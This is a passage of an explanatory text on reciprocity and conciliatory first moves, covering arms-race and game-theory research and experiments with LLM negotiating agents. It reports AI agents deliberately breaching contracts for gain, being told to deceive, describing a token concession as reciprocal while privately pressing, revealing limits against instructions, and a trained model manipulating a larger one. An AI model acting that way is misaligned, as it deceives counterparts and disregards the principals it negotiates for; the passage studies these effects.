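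Other researchers studied everyday relations between the superpowers. They used datasets of governments' acts toward one another, coded from press reports, and scored each act on a scale from conflict to cooperation. They tested whether one country's score predicted the other's later behaviour, after allowing for how the other usually behaved. The results conflict. In a table of earlier studies of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China, roughly equal numbers found general reciprocity, reciprocity by only some of the states, and no reciprocity.

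Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) examined all three countries together and found that cooperative acts tended to meet cooperative responses. None of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment, which counts against the view that pressure produces concessions. The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union overall, but over the four decades it became less consistent while the Soviet Union became more consistent. These findings are averages over many ordinary acts, so firmness could still have worked in particular crises.

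In the same year, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward reached a different conclusion about the same three countries, finding no evidence of short-term reciprocity. Each government mostly kept behaving as it had before, around an underlying level of cooperation or conflict. A crisis or a friendly gesture could push relations away from that level for a while, but they later drifted back. On this account, we would expect the warmth of 1963 to fade unless something changed the underlying relationship.

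An arms race model that Lewis Fry Richardson devised in the 1930s shows when a single move fades and when it lasts. Let *x* and *y* be the two sides' arsenals. Each side arms faster when the other has more weapons (with strength *k*) and more slowly when its own weapons become a burden (with strength *a*). A constant *g* is positive if the sides have grievances and negative if they have goodwill. The rates of change are:

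- First side: *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- Second side: *kx* − *ay* + *g*

If *a* is larger than *k* and *g* is positive, the arsenals settle at a fixed level and return to it after a one-off cut. This resembles what Rajmaira and Ward found. If *k* is larger than *a* and *g* is negative, there is a tipping point. Suppose *k* is 2, *a* is 1 and *g* is −10. The arsenals grow if they total more than 20 weapons and shrink if they total less. Two sides with 11 weapons each are therefore in an arms race, but if one cuts its arsenal to 8, the total falls to 19 and both eventually disarm. The side that made the cut rearms a little at first, which observers could mistake for failure.

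Few real relationships are likely to be so close to a tipping point, but the model still explains how the same concession can transform one relationship and have no lasting effect on another. If a counterpart returns to its old behaviour after each friendly exchange, the agent should probably stop adding gestures and try to change something permanent, such as the contract with the supplier.

Even reliable reciprocity may not improve a relationship, because governments can return hostility as well as cooperation. Goldstein and three colleagues found reciprocity in several Middle Eastern conflicts, including those between Israel and the Palestinians and between Iran and Iraq, but concluded that it was not enough to increase long-term cooperation. Governments may also disagree about which of them owes the other a concession. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, quoted by Crescenzi and colleagues,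 attributed the collapse of Soviet–American détente in the 1970s partly to each side's belief that the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

The studies disagree partly because they measured time differently. The first Soviet replies to Kennedy's June 1963 speech came within days, so a yearly total would combine the speech and the test ban in one figure and hide which came first. A weekly total would keep the order but could miss the reply to Sadat's visit, which took 16 months to become a treaty. Crescenzi and colleagues also criticise much of this research for using static models, which cannot detect a reply because they compare conditions and outcomes in the same period.

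A more serious problem is that governments choose when to conciliate. Kennedy moved after hearing from Cousins, and Sadat moved after his envoy had met the Israelis. Suppose there are 100 disputes, and in half of them both sides are ready to settle. Within a year, 80 per cent of the ready disputes and 20 per cent of the others end in agreement, whether or not one side moves first. If governments can sense readiness, they might move first in 40 of the 50 ready disputes but in only 10 of the others. Then 68 per cent of the disputes with a first move would end in agreement, compared with 32 per cent of those without one. First moves would appear to more than double the chance of agreement even though they had no effect.

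The bias can also make conciliation look worse than it is. Governments that are losing, or are frightened of a stronger opponent, may make concessions when the chance of a good response is already poor, as Britain and France did in 1938. Statistical controls can correct for this only if researchers can measure what the governments knew at the time.

Governments cannot randomize decisions such as whether a president should fly to Jerusalem. But a firm whose purchasing agent deals with hundreds of counterparts could choose at random which of them receive a small conciliatory first move, then compare how the two groups behave. The firm would learn more about its own counterparts this way than from the diplomatic record.

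## How AI agents respond to cooperative and yielding counterparts

When the counterpart is an AI agent, a firm can run this kind of experiment without risking a real deal. Many negotiating agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. If the pump maker knows which model the lift maker uses, it can set up the same one and negotiate with it hundreds of times. Researchers have run similar tests in games and simulated deals. Some of the models they tested return cooperation almost as reliably as tit for tat, some hardly ever cooperate, and some keep a contract until the last payment and then break it. Findings about people therefore apply to only some models.

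### What models do after a friendly or hostile move

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each model received the rules and the history of play as text, with neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect", and was usually told that there would be ten rounds. Each played against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, and many models also played one another.

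Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the largest models played only against fixed rules while the smaller ones also played against each other. A fairer comparison is how each model responded to its opponent's last move, and the table gives those rates for seven models. The last column uses the rates to calculate how many rounds, on average, two copies of a model stuck in mutual defection would play before either cooperated, assuming each round is independent.

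| Model | Released | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Rounds before a copy breaks the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 83.6% | 0.3% | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 77.5% | 2.8% | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 10.5% | 2.8% | 18 |
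| GPT-5 Nano | August 2025 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 14.3% | 22.2% | 2.5 |

Generous tit for tat would need 1.8 rounds, and most of these models are far less forgiving. Two of them can therefore stay deadlocked for a long time even if both would reciprocate cooperation, which is a reason for one side to move first. Llama 3.3 is an exception. It cooperated more often with opponents that had just defected, so a conciliatory move would be wasted on it.

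We can't tell from the table whether a first move would work on the others, because the rates combine every kind of history. A program that plays grim trigger would score much like Gemini 3 Flash, but it would ignore a forecast sent after two weeks of deadlock because of the earlier defections. A program that plays tit for tat could get similar scores, but it would reciprocate with its next order. Affonso thinks the Gemini 3 models resemble grim trigger and the larger Claude models resemble tit for tat, but a direct test would have to start the game in a deadlock.

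The models differ further in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, well above the 10 to 20 per cent usual among people. If the pump maker's agent faces a model like Gemini 3 Pro, it should avoid announcing which exchange is the last, and should certainly not save its largest concession for it.

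Nor does one version of a model predict the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A lift maker that has behaved well for a year could become a different counterpart overnight because its supplier updated the software. The pump maker's agent should probably go back to small steps if it learns of such a change. (Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the largest models, so small differences between them mean little.)

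### Breaking a contract with a partner that keeps it

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with more at stake than in a matrix game. A customer and a catering supplier carry out an eleven-week contract, in which the customer pays one week and the supplier delivers the next. They cannot talk or renegotiate after signing. The study used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all recent models when it appeared in August 2026, and told them simply to maximise their own gain.

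Each model played 180 games in which it had a contract with a partner. The partner kept to the contract until the model broke it, and then stopped dealing. The share of games in which the model broke the contract ranged from 16 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a supplier to 90 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the food, and by doing so earned about 6 per cent more than a customer that followed the contract.

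A supplier programmed to comply broke the contract in only 2.8 per cent of games, so bad luck, such as missing deliveries or spoiled food, probably explains only some of the breaches. The models also did not behave better when the contracts were easier to fulfil. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

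The same models were much better at protecting themselves. When the partner never paid or delivered anything, they withheld payment or delivery in return in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the games where they had the chance, though some were slow to do so. As suppliers to this partner, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it gave up, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. With the honest partner, Claude Opus 5 made an average profit of 54.

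The breaches may be less worrying for a cooperative mover than they look, because the game gave the models little reason to keep the contract. The partner could punish a breach only by refusing to deal again, which is no threat after the last delivery. Telling the models that they would deal with the partner again, or forbidding them to break the contract first, reduced breaches more than any other change to their instructions. With such prompts the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, though the models also earned less. So the lift maker's instructions to its agent may matter as much as which model it uses. The pump maker usually cannot see those instructions, but it can arrange the exchange so that neither side has much left to gain by walking away at the end.

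### Demanding more from agents that like to agree

In a game with more players, AI agents also made concessions to a tougher negotiator. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game resembling *Risk*, in which four players each try to capture two secret regions. Players can make and break private deals, such as promises not to attack. The six models dated from April 2025 (GPT-4.1 Mini) to March 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

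O'Neill and colleagues replayed the same 162 starting positions, changing one player's instructions at a time. An ordinary agent won 36 of these games (22.2 per cent), while one instructed to propose deals that favoured itself won 50 (30.9 per cent). The tougher agent accepted an offer without a counteroffer in 51.5 per cent of its deals, down from 68.5, but still reached a deal in 95.1 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 93.9 per cent before. This is the best evidence so far for holding firm against AI agents, because the agent won more games without the extra impasses that toughness tends to cause in bargaining between people.

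A less combative instruction worked just as well. Players could place troops on a rival's territory to help it, and a version of the agent told to seek more of this support also won 30.9 per cent of games. The promises of support it made rose from 0.36 to 0.53 per deal, and those it received rose from 0.29 to 0.56. The agent could give more and still win more because it asked for something each time. A party that follows Osgood's approach and leaves the form of the reply open might do worse with these models than one that names a fair return.

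An agent told to deceive when necessary won 32.7 per cent of games, slightly more than either. But only one player can win this game, and a liar's reputation disappears when it ends, whereas two purchasing agents can both save money and will need the same supplier next month. The differences are also modest evidence on their own, since each amounts to fewer than 20 extra wins and the researchers tested five changes to the instructions.

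### When one agent yields and the other follows

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe what looks like a successful unilateral concession. Two agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of both bids, and it must pay what it bid. The whole resource is worth 2 to either of them. These rules give the following profits:

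| First agent's bid | Second agent's bid | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Purely selfish agents settle at bids of 0.5 each. An agent that drops to 0.1 alone gives up 0.27 in profit for that round and more than doubles the other's profit. In one run, the first agent dropped to 0.1 while the second dropped to 0.2. The first agent stayed at 0.1 instead of retaliating against the higher bid, reasoning that it was already better off than at the start and that the other would probably match it. Over repeated runs of ten rounds, the agents approached the outcome that was best for both.

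However, the prompt had supplied most of the idea. It explained that both agents would profit if they lowered their bids together, set a low-bid state as the goal, and suggested an unusually low bid to "signal your intent to cooperate". It also told the agent to match a low bid and punish exploitation. The model added some patience when the other agent only partly reciprocated. Agents told only to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the selfish bids. Agents told to maximise profit over many rounds, without these hints, changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. The experiment shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro can carry out a conciliatory plan with a partner that has the same plan, but not that a stranger's agent will respond to one.

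Yao and colleagues traced a similar exchange in a second game, in which two sellers choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. Each began at 5 units and earned 25. The first cut its output to 4, which reduced its profit to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The second then cut its output too, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75 and earned 28.1. The first seller's sacrifice of 1 brought it a gain of about 3 in every later round. When the experimenters made one seller overproduce, the other retaliated at once, then forgave just as quickly when the offender cut back.

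Cooperation weakened as the last round approached. It also broke down when one seller stood to gain much more than the other, or when several agents could see only the total and not each agent's actions, since an agent's concession cannot start an exchange if nobody can tell who made it. In both games, cooperation also harms others, because the bidders pay the resource's owner less and the sellers charge their customers more. Two purchasing agents that learned to cooperate like this against their supplier might be breaking competition law.

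Agents can also claim to reciprocate while conceding very little. A transcript in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) shows two agents dividing $100. One lowered its demand from $85 to $75. The other raised its offer from $5 to $10, called this "a meaningful reciprocal step" and asked for another large reduction. In its private reasoning, it mentioned instructions to keep up the pressure and use reciprocal concessions tactically. If both continued at this rate, the agent making the larger concessions would end up with about $32. This is only one exchange, but it is a good reason for the pump maker's agent to compare what it receives with what it gave, and to disregard how the counterpart describes its concession.

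### Agents that give too much away

The pump maker also has to worry about its own agent. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither was supposed to know the other's limit. People given the same task settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4o Mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1 Nano at $228,500. When playing the seller, several of the models revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

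Shah and colleagues interpret GPT-4.1 Mini's smooth, flexible bidding as a buyer as premature yielding. But the buyer in those negotiations got the best price possible, so the sellers more clearly gave in. A second experiment provides better evidence of premature yielding. One side had a strong alternative to the deal or was under time pressure, but the models often ignored this, and some even conceded more when they were in the stronger position. All four models are small and old, dating from July 2024 to April 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the models a firm would use now.

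*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger but not newer models. The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, and a replication used DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some versions, one side received a ranked list of what the other cared about. A good negotiator would use the list to concede terms that matter more to the other side and ask for something valuable in return.

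The agents understood the lists of priorities and referred to them early in their reasoning, then used them mostly to please the other side. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither knew the other's priorities. Requiring agents to write down what they would give and ask for before making each offer did not make the final deals more efficient. The first price either side mentioned predicted the outcome much better than the two sides' real priorities did.

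A counterpart that reads the pump maker's forecast may accommodate it, which benefits the pump maker. If the pump maker's own agent has the same habit, many of its concessions will be unintended. A friendly first move should be a deliberate choice with a known risk, and an agent that reveals its lowest price without weighing that risk hasn't made one. The result on first prices is also a reason to make conciliatory moves in something other than the opening price.

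One remedy is to take the decision away from the language model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an agent that negotiates with trucking firms. A formula sets every offer, and an optional language model only puts it into words. The agent concedes quickly if its target rate is less than 3 per cent above its lowest rate, and holds firm early on if the gap is wider. It never retracts an offer, even if the target changes during the negotiation. It reached agreement about as often as an unconstrained 20-billion-parameter model and saved about as much money, and truckers' persuasive messages could not raise its offers. The pump maker could likewise set its $1,000 and $3,000 caps outside the language model.

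### Trusted, and still refused

Osgood expected that keeping small promises would build trust, and that this trust would make larger agreements possible. With AI agents, keeping small promises can build trust that doesn't lead to larger agreements.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 projects in turn, each with several issues. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project, the other agents read the public record and rated how much they trusted one another, and they carried these ratings into the next negotiation. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from 2025.

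In the main version, two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers. By the fifth project, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments, but the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Roughly half or more of the projects still failed, although each had a possible deal acceptable to all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur.

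Agents favoured proposers they trusted. When an offer was better for them than no deal, they accepted it 46 to 58 per cent of the time from a trusted proposer and 19 to 42 per cent of the time from a distrusted one. They still turned down about half of these offers from trusted proposers. Some wrote that it was too early to settle with so many rounds left, and others that the saboteur would block the deal anyway.

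Guidance on how to use the scores helped Grok a great deal but made little difference to Gemini. In games with one hard bargainer, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5 per cent without scores to 68.5 per cent with scores and guidance. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the guidance along with the scores that unguided agents had produced. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points over the unguided agents in those games, so the unguided agents had enough information but failed to act on it.

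The pump maker's agent might therefore keep every promise for two months, earn the lift maker's trust and still get no joint order. It may help if the agent says what the record implies, for instance that both firms have shared four forecasts without misuse and could safely place one order together. A deadline might also help, since much of the delay came from agents that thought they had time to wait.

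### Simulated wars

Models look least conciliatory in games about war. *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) put models including GPT-5.2 and a version of Claude through simulated nuclear crises. Their options included eight conciliatory actions, ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model used any of the eight, even when it was losing. When models did de-escalate, they only used less force than before.

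In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 fought a war in which neither could see the whole map. They accepted 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums, so threats worked no better than offers. The scoring explains some of the refusals, because peace gave each side 1 point and victory gave the winner 3. If defeat scores 0, a model should refuse peace whenever it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning, and both sides can easily think so at once.

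Neither game is good evidence about motors. A peace proposal is an offer to bargain, not a unilateral conciliatory move, and the word "nuclear" may lead a model to imitate the leaders it has read about. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model is equally friendly in every situation. On a smaller scale, Affonso similarly found that the models that cooperated most in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when they had to divide a sum.

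### Announcements and the missing test of GRIT

Messages affect how these agents behave. In the simulated conflicts of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages reduced fighting, and each model encouraged peace differently. GPT-5 proposed rules, GPT-5 Mini repeated pledges to reciprocate, Claude Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership, and Gemini appealed to joint gains in 36 per cent of its messages. Agents also used messages to argue openly for attack. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) let agents send one short sentence before each move, with a warning that it was not binding. Play became more stable, though not necessarily more peaceful.

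Tone also affects how well an agent negotiates, though a warm tone is not a concession. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), outside participants wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well the agents did. Shah and colleagues, summarising this work, report that warm agents reached agreement more often and were better at finding deals that benefited both sides.

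No published experiment seems to have tested GRIT, or any series of announced unilateral concessions, between AI agents. The closest example is a single conversation in *ALSO*, where two agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 chose among twelve strategies as they talked. One played a homeowner who wanted a relative's partner to move out, and the other played the partner, who wanted to stay. Without the strategies, the agents repeated themselves until time ran out. With them, one agent first acknowledged the other's position, and a later turn under the GRIT instruction drew out a small concession. They agreed that the partner could stay a couple more weeks, and an automated judge scored this at about 0.89 out of 1.

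We can't tell from that conversation what GRIT contributed, because another strategy came just before it. It is also unclear whether the homeowner won. The homeowner wanted to tell the guest they were no longer welcome, and the agent conceded two weeks to get an agreement. A judge that rewards harmony will overstate how well conciliation serves the principal whose interests are conceded.

A proper test would start with two agents that have already withheld their forecasts for several rounds. The mover would follow a script, with a formula like Nguyen's in control of every concession, so that only the counterpart's behaviour could vary. Six versions of the mover would separate the parts of Osgood's strategy:

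| What the mover does | What the version tests |
|---|---|
| Keeps withholding | How often deadlocks end on their own |
| Announces goodwill but sends nothing | Words alone |
| Sends one month of its forecast each round, unannounced | Deeds alone |
| Announces each month's forecast, then sends it | Words and deeds together |
| Does the same, with larger steps after each reply | Graduation |
| Sends the whole forecast at once | Small steps against one large one |

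The counterparts should include several current models from different companies, each given different instructions: to maximise profit on this deal, to maximise profit over many deals, or to take whatever it can get. The main measure should be the mover's earnings. Researchers should also record whether the counterpart raises its demands after a concession. The deterrence model predicts that it will, but researchers cannot observe this in a game with only two moves.

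If 30 per cent of counterparts respond to one version of a conciliatory move and 40 per cent to another, it takes about 360 negotiations per version to detect the difference reliably. That would have been a huge study for Lindskold or Deutsch, but software can run it in an afternoon. However, more runs with the same model only make the estimate for that model more precise. Results from GPT-4o Mini would have been a poor basis for predicting how GPT-5 Mini behaves, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each new release.

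## What changes when the disposition is built in and known

The lift maker can run the same kind of test on the pump maker's agent, note which openings draw a concession, and use the best one in the real negotiation. If a human buyer gives way too easily, a few counterparts find out, and they may never tell each other. Anyone with an account can find the same weakness in a deployed model, and every firm that uses the model shares it.

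### How cheaply a counterpart can find the limit

Suppose the pump maker's agent will give up at most a fixed sum, and the lift maker knows only that the sum is between zero and $30,000. The lift maker can demand $15,000 from a practice copy of the model, then $7,500 or $22,500 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Nine practice runs locate the limit to within $60, and the pump maker sees none of them. This estimate is less exact if the pump maker has given its agent private instructions, so a firm should set its own limits rather than rely on the model's defaults.

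Training can automate the search for exploits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to earn as much as it could against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The two players could send messages before dividing coins that were worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it convinced the large model that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled the small model to more coins under the game's rules. GPT-5 Nano could be exploited in a similar way, though in only one training run. Both targets were using little reasoning, so a current model at full effort might resist better.

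Piche and colleagues also trained three kinds of agent for the coin game. Cooperators learned to maximise the two players' joint earnings, greedy agents learned to maximise their own, and reciprocators learned with a method that accounts for how the other player will respond. The table gives average earnings per round.

| Agent | Paired with its own kind | Paired with a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
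|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A greedy agent that exploited a cooperator earned only 0.7 more than cooperators earn with each other, while the cooperator lost 32.4. Even that small gain is enough to attract a counterpart that cares only about its own earnings. Against reciprocators, a greedy agent earned less than a cooperator did, 30.0 compared with 37.1. But reciprocators also exploited the cooperators, taking 44.9 from them in those games. Training was also unreliable, since two of the eight runs meant to produce reciprocators produced greedy agents instead.

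An agent that gives up on a counterpart after two unanswered moves is less protected when counterparts can change their names. If the pump maker's agent risks $1,000 on each newcomer, a lift maker that approaches it through ten shell companies can take $10,000. The agent can prevent this by capping its combined exposure or by checking who owns each firm before making any concession.

### A concession that everyone expects

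A built-in concession is also weaker evidence of goodwill. The political risk Kennedy took in 1963 was a sign of his sincerity, but a model that makes the same opening gesture to every customer doesn't show sincerity by making it.

Suppose the lift maker thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the pump maker intends to keep cooperating. If the software sends one month's forecast for 90 per cent of its users, whatever they intend, receiving the forecast leaves that estimate at 0.3. Now suppose the software sends the forecast only when a user switches the feature on, and that 60 per cent of sincere users do so but only 15 per cent of exploiters. Receiving the same forecast then raises the estimate to 0.63. A developer that wants its users' gestures to be evidence of their intentions should therefore let users choose whether to make them.

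However, a known disposition can make signals less necessary. If the lift maker knows that the pump maker's model nearly always cooperates, it needs no further assurance as long as it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation, as in a stag hunt. But if it would rather exploit a cooperator, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can use the same knowledge to exploit the pump maker.

### Who pays for the generosity

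The developer chooses the disposition, but the principal bears any loss it causes. A pump maker that has told its agent to get a joint order has not necessarily agreed to give away its forecasts. It may not learn that the agent has done so until the lift maker books the pump maker's busiest week. Small losses are also hard to notice. If a model handles $10 billion of purchases a year and concedes 1 per cent more than it needs to, its users lose $100 million in total, though each may be satisfied with its own deals.

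When both sides use the same generous model, one user gains what the other loses, so some of that money stays among the model's users. The rest goes to firms with tougher agents, which gives everyone a reason to switch to one. People seem to make similar choices about human representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a shared target, and voters favoured representatives who mainly pursued their own group's success. These representatives pressed the other groups to make up for what their own group did not contribute.

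A developer can reasonably decide that its model will be honest and polite to everyone, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how much of a customer's money the model may give away. The principal should approve the kind of concession and the maximum loss, and the agent should ask before going beyond either. The agent can also tell its counterpart what it lacks authority to offer, which makes a refusal less likely to look hostile.

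### Extorting a known cooperator

A counterpart can exploit a cooperative agent by defecting at times but cooperating just often enough that yielding remains the agent's best choice. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce such an arrangement alone, using a rule based only on the previous round.

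Suppose the lift maker's agent follows one of these rules and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent cooperates with probability 11/13 if both sides cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only it cooperated, 7/26 if only it defected, and 0 if both defected.

If the pump maker's agent always cooperates, only 11/13 and 7/26 come into play. The lift maker's agent switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back again with probability 7/26, so in the long run it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The averages are:

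- Lift maker: (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73
- Pump maker: (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 1.91

The lift maker earns 2.73 more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and the pump maker earns 0.91 more, a ratio of three to one. The rule keeps the ratio the same whatever the pump maker's agent does, as the long-run averages in the next table show.

| Pump maker's rule | Pump maker earns | Lift maker earns |
|---|---|---|
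| Always withhold | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one defection in three | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The pump maker earns most by giving in completely. An agent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score will therefore tend to become more cooperative, and the lift maker will take most of the benefit. Press and Dyson simulated players that improved their scores in small steps against a harsher, five-to-one rule. In every run, the extortioner ended with its maximum score of 3.94 and the other player with 1.59. A developer that tunes an agent on its past earnings could produce the same result without noticing, because the agent's score would rise throughout.

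An agent can use a longer memory to recognise extortion, but not to change the ratio the extortioner enforces. Press and Dyson proved that a player using a fixed rule based only on the last round scores exactly the same against an opponent with a longer memory as it would against some opponent that remembers one round.

An agent that understands the extortioner might change its rule can also reject an unfair division at a loss to both sides, as in the ultimatum game. The pump maker's agent can withhold its forecasts until the lift maker offers better terms. But if the lift maker has fixed its rule and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, withholding them only loses money.

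### When refusing pays

Whether to resist an extortioner depends on whether it is learning. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed Press and Dyson's assumption by fixing the victim's rule and letting the extortioner adapt. They looked for "unbending" rules, which make the extortioner earn less when it demands more.

One such rule always continues mutual cooperation and forgives some defections, but it never lets the other side gain by taking more than an equal share. It ensures that its user falls short of the cooperative payoff of 3 by twice as much as the other side does. An extortioner that demands a ratio of *r* to one earns (4*r* − 1)/(2*r* − 1) against this rule.

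| Ratio the extortioner demands | Extortioner earns | Unbending player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extortioner that wants to maximise its earnings will therefore reduce its demand until the shares are equal. Until then, the unbending player earns less than its opponent. At a ratio of three to one, the pump maker would earn 1.40 a round by resisting and 1.91 by always cooperating. Compared with always cooperating, it loses 0.51 a round while it resists and gains 1.09 a round once the lift maker accepts equal shares. Resisting earns the pump maker more overall if the equal shares then last at least half as long as the struggle did.

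A built-in disposition has an advantage here. A human buyer may tire of losing money to make a point, and the lift maker can wait for that to happen. If the lift maker knows that the pump maker's agent will never yield, it has no reason to wait. Being publicly known to be unyielding therefore makes an agent a poor target, although a generous agent becomes easy to exploit once its disposition is known.

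People often resist extortion without any theory to guide them. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program, without knowing it was a program. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as theory predicts, but the generous ones earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated 34.2 per cent of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with generous ones. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner cost a person about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

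Knowing that the partner is a machine can weaken this resistance. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they faced a computer. Extortion outscored generosity only when the students knew and had 500 rounds to learn, averaging 2.94 points a round against 2.26. In the other three conditions, it did no better than generosity, and sometimes worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Firms that deal with each other through software for years come close to the conditions in which extortion won, so an extortionate purchasing agent may do better than experience with human negotiators suggests.

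Whether resistance works also depends on what the extortioner is trying to achieve. The experiment in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* offered a bonus for competitive success, and extortioners did not give in when their partners withheld cooperation. According to Chen and Fu, the partners who resisted sometimes gave up first, though their defections reduced the extortioners' earnings. If the lift maker rewards its buyers for getting better terms than the other firm, the pump maker should expect a long struggle and may do better to order alone.

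### Agents that shape each other's learning

An extortioner that follows a fixed rule waits for its victim to adapt. Since 2018, researchers have built agents to steer how others learn, a technique called opponent shaping. The best-known early method, LOLA, included a model of the opponent's learning in the agent's updates. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned tit for tat, whereas ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. But LOLA required knowledge of how the opponent learned and too much computation for large language models.

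*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to Gemma 2, a small language model. An ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games, so its updates could reflect how its conduct changed the learner. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1.00 point a round each. The shaper earned 3.96 points a round and left the learner with 0.10, less than the learner would have got by always defecting. In training, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The shaper often had to cooperate more before it could exploit learners that began by defecting.

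The same technique can help both sides. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for the hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper present, every pair hunted the stag and both players earned about 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation. The learner, whose payoffs stayed the same, learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1.00. A conciliatory move can therefore both reveal the mover's intentions and train the counterpart to respond well.

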